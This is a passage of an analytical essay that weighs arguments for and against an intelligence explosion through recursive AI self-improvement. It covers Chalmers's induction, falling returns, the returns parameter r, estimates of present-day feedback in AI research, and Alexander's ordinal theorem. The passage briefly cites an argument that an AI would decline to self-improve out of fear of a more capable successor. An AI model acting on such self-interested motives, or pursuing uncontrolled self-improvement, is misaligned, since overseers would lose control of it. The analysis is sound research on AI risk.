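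Chalmers considers the possibility that a mind of 130 could exist even though a mind of 120 can't find a way to build it. A designer who can make only small changes may get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. He thinks this is less likely because intelligent systems can vary in so many ways, and because a designer can also make a large change to reach a promising design. He accepts that some kinds of mind may be unreachable by either method, but he expects these methods to lead far beyond ordinary human ability.

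A mind that can't design a greater one could still create a platform on which one emerges, as Kelly describes in a post on The Technium. If people ran such a platform and it happened to produce a 120, we might count that as building it. Their best result would then be 120 rather than 110, and Chalmers's premise would hold after all. But we would also have to count whatever the new machine's platforms could produce, because the same standard has to apply to people and the machine.

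In the examples so far, more intelligent systems have always been better designers. Suppose instead that *d*(*x*) = 110 for everyone, which could happen if the quality of a successor depended only on the available chips and data. People build a 110, and it can build only another 110. The machine is more intelligent than people but no better at design, so the argument fails before the first improvement. For the same reason, the machine isn't superior in everything, so it is not an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense.

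Finally, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. With *d*(*x*) = 40 + 0.5*x*, the best people can build is a 90, and the best a 90 can build is an 85.

| Case | Best result | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Line started by people, *d*(*x*) = 60 + 0.5*x* | 110, 115, 117.5, …, never above 120 | Gains do not shrink towards a limit |
| Being at 120 of other origin, same function | 120 | People could have built it |
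| Being at 130 of other origin, same function | 125 (130 if it can copy itself) | People could have built it |
| Machine at 110, *d*(*x*) = 110 for everyone | 110 | More intelligent systems are better designers |
| People at 100, *d*(*x*) = 40 + 0.5*x* | 90 | People can build something more intelligent than themselves |

The first case matters most for AI, because people are building the machines. If they can build one that is more intelligent than they are, and intelligence improves design, they needn't worry about a first machine that can't surpass itself. The open question is how far the line goes, which depends on the proportionality thesis. (*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* derives a separate limit (2019) from mathematical logic and what a designer knows about its design.)

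### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections to the explosion argument is that it confuses intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, largely because researchers used more data and larger networks. But a network that recognises speech better is no better at improving the learning algorithm, which people had to improve themselves with great effort. Walsh sees the same difficulty in people, who get better at a particular task much more easily than they get better at learning in general.

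His distinction is sound, and later writers also make it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance at tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. Yampolskiy himself says that a system that merely buys more memory gets better at its work but not at improving itself, which would require engineering a faster kind of memory.

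But the distinction between doing a task and improving at it weakens Good's argument less than Walsh suggests. A speech recogniser can't design anything, but Good stipulated a machine that surpasses people at design too. The objection works against someone who infers design ability from success at other tasks. Walsh accuses Chalmers of this, quoting Chalmers's prediction that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, "we" will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after. But here people improve the algorithm. Walsh can fairly doubt that they would succeed soon, but Chalmers has not confused doing a task with improving at it, and he says explicitly that more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

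Walsh's evidence is also a decade old. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as already speeding up its own development, with AlphaEvolve producing algorithms and AlphaChip designing chips. It adds that people still check the chip designs and decide which algorithms to use, so these systems do not improve themselves unaided.

Yampolskiy answers Walsh by arguing that a superintelligence is by definition superior to people in all domains, including AI research. This is a good answer to the claim that it might lack the relevant skill. But the definition doesn't support his further claim that it could potentially improve its successor up to any theoretical or physical limit. In the example above, the being at 120 is superior to people at AI research but can't build a 121, even though minds of 130 are physically possible. The best mind a particular designer can build may fall far short of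 what is possible.

Yampolskiy recognises that the definition doesn't settle the question. He writes that a superintelligent system will improve intelligence if that is possible, but that whether it is possible "remains a speculation". He therefore calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six he discusses. Even his conditional claim is too strong, because a system may be able to build a better one and choose not to. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable system as people do. Chalmers also thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle to an explosion.

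*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) calls Walsh's objections "far from conclusive". It argues that machines could redesign their hardware and software, think up to a million times faster than people and use more powerful mental representations. These are reasons to expect machines to surpass people, but they don't show that a machine could keep surpassing itself. On that point, the survey only mentions that Yampolskiy has replied.

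### Superior by definition

Someone could take the argument from definition further than Yampolskiy does, and argue that a being that can't build one better than itself isn't superior in all endeavours, because there is something it can't do. The being at 120 would then not be a counterexample, because it never met the definition.

Whether the being is better than people at building intelligent machines depends on how we describe the task. If the task is "build the most intelligent machine you can", the being wins, because its machine reaches 120 and theirs reaches 110. If the task is "build something more intelligent than yourself", people succeed with their 110 and the being, already at 120, fails. So if we count tasks of the second kind, people are better than the being at something.

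No being can be superior in everything if "everything" includes tasks whose target rises with the ability of whoever attempts them, and the reason has nothing to do with AI. At any chess club, a beginner can find an opponent who can beat them, but the best player in the world can't find one. Getting better at chess makes people worse at this task, yet nobody would call that a weakness in the world champion's chess. The same goes for finding a teacher who knows more than you do. A sensible definition of superiority has to leave out such tasks, including building one's own superior.

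The most intelligent being possible, if there is one, would be superior to people, yet it couldn't build anything more intelligent, because nothing more intelligent could exist.

Even if we accept the stricter definition, an explosion doesn't follow from it. The 110 machine in the human line can build a 115, so it passes the extra test, and so does every machine after it, but the line never reaches 120. We could tighten the definition again and require a machine whose successors keep improving by at least as much each time. An explosion would then follow from the existence of such a machine (as long as it and its successors used their abilities), but only because the definition already includes the explosion. Anyone who claimed that people could build such a machine would first have to show that an explosion is possible.

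Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument that a teacher suggested at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers answers that we may be unable to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain could make the gains shrink. He notes that a defender of Good's argument can say that AI design differs from teaching in these respects. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

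### Is there a level from which improvement has no limit?

With *d*(*x*) = 60 + 0.5*x*, every line of successors approaches 120 if each machine builds the best it can and copying doesn't count. With a steeper function, *d*(*x*) = 1.5*x* − 60, the outcome depends on whether the first builder is above 120. A being at 120 can again build only its equal, but one at 130 can build a 135, which can build a 142.5, and the line rises without limit. Below 120 the successors get worse, so a being at 110 builds at most a 105, which builds at most a 97.5.

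J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether such a threshold exists. He uses "universality" to mean a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Building one's equal is not enough. If people built an AI exactly as intelligent as themselves, it could build another at the same level, but neither people nor the AI would necessarily be able to build a better one. The being at exactly 120 is in this position under both functions.

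Hall gives several reasons to doubt that universality is possible. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans learn a great deal in childhood and then level off. Attempts to build self-improving programs had all stalled, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall thinks came closest. These examples show that a mind can learn without being able to improve itself indefinitely, but they don't rule out a mind that can, since all of them may lie below the threshold, as Hall himself suggests.

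On the other side, Hall points to evolution, which went beyond single-celled life even though one might have expected it to stall there, because the number of possible changes grows with complexity. He finds the scientific community the most convincing example. An individual has limited memory and dies, but Hall sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence would let us build a machine version of that community, and he concludes that universality is possible.

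The example of science supports less than he claims. The scientific community may have a limit that we can't see. The line from 110 towards 120 also improves in every generation, and an observer who saw only the improvements could think it had no limit. Learning more is also different from becoming better at learning. Scientists know far more than they did three hundred years ago, but it doesn't follow that the scientific community can build a better one, which can build a better one still, without end.

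Hall thinks an average person may be just below the threshold. He suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how much a small difference in starting level could matter. He expects any takeoff to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and to be slower as a result.

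Walsh objects to treating the human level as a tipping point. Human intelligence covers a range, he says, and advocates don't specify whether a machine has to exceed the average person or the most intelligent one. When they argue that people are special because only people can design new intelligence, they assume that people can design a machine capable of starting an explosion, which is what they need to prove. Yampolskiy replies that a person with unlimited time and memory can compute anything a computer can, but an old home computer with unlimited memory can do the same, so this doesn't make the human level a threshold for self-improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy admits that nobody knows the minimum level and that it may be well above the human one.

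In The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, Kelly is equally unsure whether people are above the threshold. He thinks a frog certainly can't invent a mind greater than its own and a chimpanzee probably can't. People can at least vaguely imagine a greater mind, and he suspects they mistake this for being able to build one. His only promising example is Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, so his evidence is long out of date. But he is right that building one greater mind wouldn't show that every possible mind can be built. Under the first function, for example, people at 100 can build a mind at 110, but 130 is never reached.

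Hall concludes that if people are universal learners, they could, given enough time, understand anything that any other universal learner could. Machines might be faster and have more memory, but they would differ from people only in quantity. If the same holds for design, the "most intelligent machine that people can design" in Chalmers's short argument doesn't exist, because people could always design a better one with more time. Machines could design nothing that people couldn't eventually design too. A machine could then be a better designer only by working faster, so Chalmers's comparison would need a deadline.

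## Whether gains carry over from one generation to the next

A machine that builds one slightly better than itself may still be dozens of generations away from superintelligence. In 2010, Chalmers gave a formal argument that the improvements would continue from AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) to AI++ (at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse).

### From AI+ to AI++

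Chalmers gives the name AI₁ to the first AI+ and AI₀ to its creator, whether human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and he counts one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, AI₃ is the same for AI₂, and so on. The argument has three premises:

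1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

It follows that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless there is a defeater. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop.

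Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 3 requires a scale on which enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which extends the series by mathematical induction. AI₁ exists, and each system in the series leads to the next, so the series never ends.

Premise 2 rests on the claim that if a system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Suppose people at 100 build a system at 110, so δ is 10 points. That system must then be able to build one at 120 or higher, which must be able to build one at 130 or higher, and so on. Chalmers's short argument required only that a better designer's best machine be better by *some* margin. In the earlier example, where the best successor of a system at *x* is 60 + 0.5*x*,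 the system at 110 builds one at 115. That is enough for the short argument, but 115 is only 5 points above 110, so there is no AI₂ and the induction fails at its first step.

The proportionality thesis is the claim that design ability always rises in proportion to intelligence. It doesn't specify how long each generation takes to build. If each generation took twice as long as the one before, and the first took a day, the 49th would take about 770 billion years. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain, to conclude that AI++ would come soon after AI+.

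Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold for every possible system, or forever. He needs only some property φ, such as a type of architecture, where people can build an AI+ with φ, and every system with φ can build a significantly more intelligent one that also has φ. The thesis can fail after the first hundred generations if a hundred are enough to reach superintelligence. The series could even start with a system that is below human level overall but able to improve itself.

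These restrictions make the thesis easier to believe, but it still needs a definition of φ. If φ just means "able to build a better system with the same ability", the premise about successors is true by definition, and the dispute is then entirely about whether people can build the first such system.

### Falling returns

Chalmers describes how the thesis might fail. Beyond a certain point, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, the machines would score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and so on. Each machine would build a better one, but none would ever score above about 121.4. With a steady 10% gain per generation, they would pass 100 times the starting score in 49 generations.

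Many possibilities lie between these two. Suppose the gain always shrinks by the same rule: if one machine is *g* times as intelligent as its maker, its successor is *g*ᵉ times as intelligent as the machine. Economists call the exponent *e* an elasticity. For small gains, it is roughly the fraction of each percentage gain that carries over to the next generation. If *e* is below 1, the total gain over all generations is *g*^(1/(1 − *e*)), where *g* is now the first gain. With a first gain of 10%, this gives:

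| Elasticity *e* | Final level, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 |
| 0.98 | 117 |
| 1 | no limit |

So the proportionality thesis has to be very nearly true, but not exactly true. At an elasticity of 0.98, the line still passes a hundredfold gain, although it needs 168 generations instead of 49. At 0.9, it ends at only 2.6 times the starting level. A larger first gain allows a lower elasticity. If the first machine is twice as intelligent as its makers, 0.85 is just enough for a hundredfold gain.

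Yampolskiy pointed out to Walsh that gains can also shrink with each generation while intelligence still grows without limit. This happens if the first gain is 10% and later gains are a half of that 10%, then a third of it, then a quarter, and so on. But a hundredfold increase would then take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so the absence of a limit would make no practical difference.

### The argument without general intelligence

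Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. Its first premise is that some capacity G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings an at least proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. The second is that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves. The third is that some capacity H that people care about rises when G rises far enough. If there are no defeaters, G will then explode, and H with it. In the original argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G might instead be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

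He makes this precise in a formal analysis. Let G′, the successor function for G, be the highest level of G that a system can give to something it creates. G "strictly tracks" G′ if, whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. Suppose that G strictly tracks G′ and that people with a G of 100 build a machine with 110. The machine has 1.1 times as much G as people, so its G′ is at least 1.1 times theirs. Their G′ is at least 110, because they built the machine, so the machine can build one with at least 121. That one can build one with at least 133.1, and so on.

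If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in G, the number of generations needed is the logarithm of 100 to base δ, rounded up, where δ is the first ratio. That is 49 generations for a ratio of 1.1 and 7 for a ratio of 2. If the required level of H requires a thousandfold increase in G, the numbers rise to 73 and 10.

The link between G and H is much looser than the link between G and G′, because Chalmers doesn't specify how much H rises when G does. If scientific ability rose by one point for every tenfold increase in programming ability, for example, 49 generations of 10% gains would raise programming ability a hundredfold but scientific ability by only two points. H would still grow without limit if G did, but growth this slow would hardly count as an explosion.

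Chalmers notes that most capacities people care about, such as doing science, making peace or being happy, are probably not self-amplifying, so they will explode only if they correlate with one that is. He calls the possibility that they don't correlate a "correlation obstacle". For example, programming ability might explode without any improvement in solving social problems. Part of his answer is that designers need not have a capacity themselves if they can create systems that have it. A brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else, but it may be better at designing happy systems, which it could choose to build alongside the main line of successive designers.

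This version answers critics who say that intelligence is not one thing, but it doesn't show that any capacity is self-amplifying. Programming ability is a natural candidate, but building better AI also takes judgement about which experiments to run, and a system could become a far better programmer without improving at that. Chalmers allows for this, since G and H can be *jointly* self-amplifying, meaning that high values of both lead to higher values of each. The weaker capacity could then limit growth in the other.

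### Turing and the average human

Chalmers considers three reasons why no capacity might amplify itself, which he calls structural obstacles. The first is that people might already be near the upper limit of intelligence. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to hit the limit recently. Another is that people might not be able to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He replies that people can probably emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them.

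The remaining obstacle is diminishing returns, which he considers perhaps the most serious of the three. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing important.

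Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. An explosion requires high returns over many generations, and sceptics can agree that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

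Chalmers could avoid the second objection by letting G be design ability. But then, as Thorstad points out, the example would have to show that the machines Turing designed were themselves good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. If we judge by the results, he was vastly better, and a large difference in ability that has a large effect is no evidence of more-than-proportionate returns.

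These objections seem decisive against the Turing example, so the thesis has little support in Chalmers's paper. He claims only that it has "some plausibility". He adds that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect returns on research to fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The number of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration per billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold,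 and the industry kept up the pace by putting vastly more people and money into research.

Thorstad argues that machines would also find new ideas increasingly hard to discover, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain and not in the researcher. Machines may be better than people at mastering a growing body of knowledge, but they will still find the easy ideas before the hard ones. Even a mild decline in research productivity would compound over many generations into a large one.

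He also warns against extending a trend just because it has lasted for a while. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

All this is good evidence that each improvement will take more work than the last. But improvement won't necessarily slow down, because design effort may rise too. Thorstad quotes a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" (the design effort, weighted by quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort needed for one unit of improvement). If recalcitrance rises by half while design effort doubles, improvement speeds up by a third. Thorstad accepts the formula but objects to Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low, such as the quick gains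 that might follow the first emulation of a human brain. He argues that these reasons show at most that the early improvements would be easy.

Progress in semiconductors didn't slow between 1971 and 2014, because research effort rose as fast as research productivity fell. People had to supply the extra effort, and they couldn't have kept multiplying it forever. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply it, since better AI means more and better researchers. We therefore have to compare how much harder the problem gets with each improvement to how much more research the improved AI can do.

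### The returns parameter *r*

This comparison can be made with the parameter *r*, which Tom Davidson and Houlden (2025) define in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), apply *r* to a scenario in which AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed.

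Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI has improved in some other way that helps research as much. This measure is a ratio scale, because twice as many copies is a real multiple, so it avoids much of the rescaling objection. However, somebody still has to judge how many extra copies an increase in ability is worth.

Suppose *r* is 2. Total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, for software to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, which means ideas are getting harder to find. But if research effort rises in proportion to software quality, it also doubles with each doubling of software. The next doubling then needs 1.41 times as much research, done twice as fast, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long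 as the last.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for seven doublings (128-fold) if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 127 years |

Progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, even though every doubling takes more research than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's terms for the possible outcomes. The outcome is "foom" if a proportional improvement in software brings a more than proportional increase in the research that AI does next, and "fizzle" if the increase is less than proportional. Software that fizzles in this sense, with an *r* of 0.5 for example, still improves without limit given enough time, whereas the series in Chalmers's case of falling returns never gets more than 21% above its start.

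Thorstad's example has a high *r*. Chip capacity doubled twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014, while annual research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. If total research grew in the same proportion, *r* was about 5. If each doubling of capacity had also doubled research effort, chip design would have accelerated sharply despite the fall in productivity. Thorstad would deny that doubling capacity doubles research effort, since he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the underlying hardware. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much extra research a better system can do, which can't be settled by showing that productivity falls.

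### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies an *r* above 1. Davidson and Houlden put the median at 1.2. They start from an estimate of how the efficiency of training computer vision systems rose with the number of researchers, and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
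| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning, also count | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware, with fresh easy ideas to try on it | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

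The adjustments are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, and several are guesses. The first one doubles *r*. Without it, *r* would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the uncertainty and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating, at least initially, but this mostly restates the range, since about 58% of their distribution lies above 1.

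The acceleration would also be gentler than the simple formula implies. Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by a factor *p*, so that each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. The factor is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and because extra researchers contribute less without extra computing power for experiments. With their middle values, *p* is 0.3, so if *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

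They also assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches its physical limit. If that limit is 40 doublings away and *r* starts at 1.2, *r* falls by 0.03 with each doubling and drops below 1 after seven. Software would be 128 times better by then, and progress would slow from there.

They nevertheless estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth. At their middle values, most of the progress comes from a sudden jump at the start. They assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that software progress immediately becomes about eight times faster. Such a jump could transform the world even with an *r* slightly below 1. But most of the gain comes from adding researchers rather than from each machine being better at designing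 machines than the last.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

AI already does some of the research on AI, so one can ask whether the feedback is strong enough today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an estimate. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can keep up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

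- the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort
- the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1% increase in AI capability
- the percentage by which AI capability rises for each 1% increase in the efficiency of algorithms

An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research at about 1. They measure capability by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index so that each extra point multiplies capability by a fixed amount. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate, those points must at least double research effort, which works out at roughly 15% more effort per point.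 The choice of capability scale doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, because capability appears in both the points gained per doubling of efficiency and the effort gained per point, and cancels out when the two are multiplied.

They then compare this threshold with experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was still uncertain whether AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

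The 9% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' tasks are only part of research. But it is an average over the whole period, and the recent gain could be larger. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is equally uncertain. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If everything else is unchanged, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the observed 9% would be enough. Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the economists involved called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.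 The estimate is better than none, but it is too uncertain to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

### Bottlenecks and narrow gains

Even if feedback passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues build the same idea into a model of AI progress. Suppose training an AI system involves two procedures that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the computing power that procedure uses by a factor of a thousand reduces the total from 100 units to 50.05, so efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising. They call this a growth spurt. Progress resumes only if AI learns to improve the other procedure too.

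Computing power could be a bottleneck. Evidence suggests that many improvements in algorithms work best in very large training runs. In an extreme case, capability might equal computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, with efficiency counting only up to the amount of computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 would increase capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 would add nothing. However, researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind only because they expected ever larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different kinds.

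Eth and Davidson expect two obstacles to slow progress: fixed computing power limits the number of experiments, and each new model may take months to train. But they think progress could still accelerate, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

The supply of chips need not stay fixed either, because more capable AI earns money that can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback along with the feedback from research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the simulation shows that the two kinds of feedback together can overcome diminishing returns under plausible-looking assumptions.

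An acceleration could also be confined to a few abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. AI might therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at work that depends on scarce data or on judgement. This is a more specific form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, with narrow capability as G and broad capability as H. But a narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and its successors could then become better at the other kinds of work too.

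## Proofs that limit what a designer can build

Nobody has measured the successor function for intelligence, so estimates of how quickly gains shrink remain uncertain. A few mathematical results show that certain designers can't build anything above their own level. These results would make measurement unnecessary if their premises fit a machine that designs machines and if "level" had the meaning that Good's argument requires.

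Samuel Alexander (2020) argues in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* that, under idealised assumptions, an AGI can't create a more intelligent AGI without outside help. The result covers one theoretical type of intelligence, the ability to name large ordinals. He had proved the underlying theorem a year earlier in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, where he presents it as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

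### Programs that print programs

Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. The next ordinals are ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. The ordinals ω² and ω^ω come much later, followed by far larger ones.

Although counting up can go on forever, counting down from any ordinal, however large, ends after finitely many steps. Only finite numbers lie below ω, so the first step down from ω has to land on one of them. If it lands on a billion, at most a billion steps remain. From ω·2, the first step might land on ω plus a billion, but within about a billion more steps the count has to drop below ω, and then only finitely many steps remain.

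Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs, in a way meant to capture what it takes for an AI to write an AI. The AI it writes should be able to write AI too, so it isn't enough for a program to print programs, or even to print programs that print programs. He therefore takes the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set if everything it prints belongs to the set, and calls its members notations. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal above the ordinals of everything it prints.

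| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | the program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | the program for 1 | 2 |
| Start with `End`, print it, wrap it in `Print('…')`, print the result, and repeat forever | the programs for 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| `Print(…)` around the program for ω | the program for ω | ω + 1 |

`End` belongs to the set because it prints nothing that could break the rule. A program that prints itself does not belong, since its ordinal would have to be larger than itself.

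We could keep wrapping programs in `Print` to reach ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, but it is quicker to notice the pattern and write a loop that prints them all, which gives ω·2. Similar loops give ω·3 and ω·4, and a loop that writes those loops gives ω². Each shortcut needs a new idea. Alexander conjectures that each one also takes more intelligence than the last, which is why he measures intelligence this way.

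### The ordinal measure

An agent's score is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal that has a program the agent knows to be an ordinal notation. An agent that recognises only programs for 0, 1 and 2 scores 3. An agent that recognises a program for every finite number, but none for ω or anything larger, scores ω.

In this sense, an agent "knows" a fact if it would list the fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. It is truthful if everything it knows is true. Alexander also assumes that agents draw every logical conclusion from what they know, however long that takes. No real system does this, but he compares such idealisations to the frictionless planes of physics.

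No program can recognise every notation. If one could, a program that printed them all would itself be a notation, and its ordinal would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Every mechanical agent therefore has a limit on this scale. Alexander counts this as an advantage over Hibbard's levels of difficulty, where some agents have no limit.

Chalmers's premise that enough significant improvements add up to AI++ is plausible only if intelligence behaves like ordinary numbers, where enough steps of any fixed size will pass any number. The scale lacks this property. Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better sub-agents but keeps each of them less intelligent than itself. If the master scores ω and the sub-agents score 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sub-agents improve forever and never catch up.

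### The theorem

Suppose that a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. The theorem states that X scores higher than Y. Informally, the proof goes as follows:

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing all the programs it knows to be notations. Y is a program, so there is also a program P that prints exactly this list.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write P. It writes a general simulator for agents that have received this order, and pastes Y's code into it.
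3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that every program on the list is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is Y's score by definition.
6. X's score is above the ordinal of every notation X recognises, including P. So X scores higher than Y.

For example, if Y scores ω, then P stands for ω and X scores at least ω + 1.

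The proof also covers a system that modifies itself, if it knows in advance what the modified version's code will be and that this version will be truthful. The same limit applies when a system chooses a design at random. If X picks one of ten designs at random and knows that the result will be truthful, it must know that all ten are truthful, so each of them scores lower than X.

Suppose that X₁ creates X₂, X₂ creates X₃ and so on, and that each agent knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. The scores fall with every generation, and a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the series must end. Alexander says that one agent "totally endorses" another if it knows these two things about it. Even people who reject his measure must accept that a series of agents in which each totally endorses the next can't go on forever.

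But the series can be extremely long. An agent that scores ω could create one that scores a billion, allowing a billion more generations. Chalmers needed only 49 generations of 10% gains for a hundredfold increase, so the fact that a series must end does little to rule out an explosion. The falling scores would matter much more if they measured design ability.

### What the score leaves out

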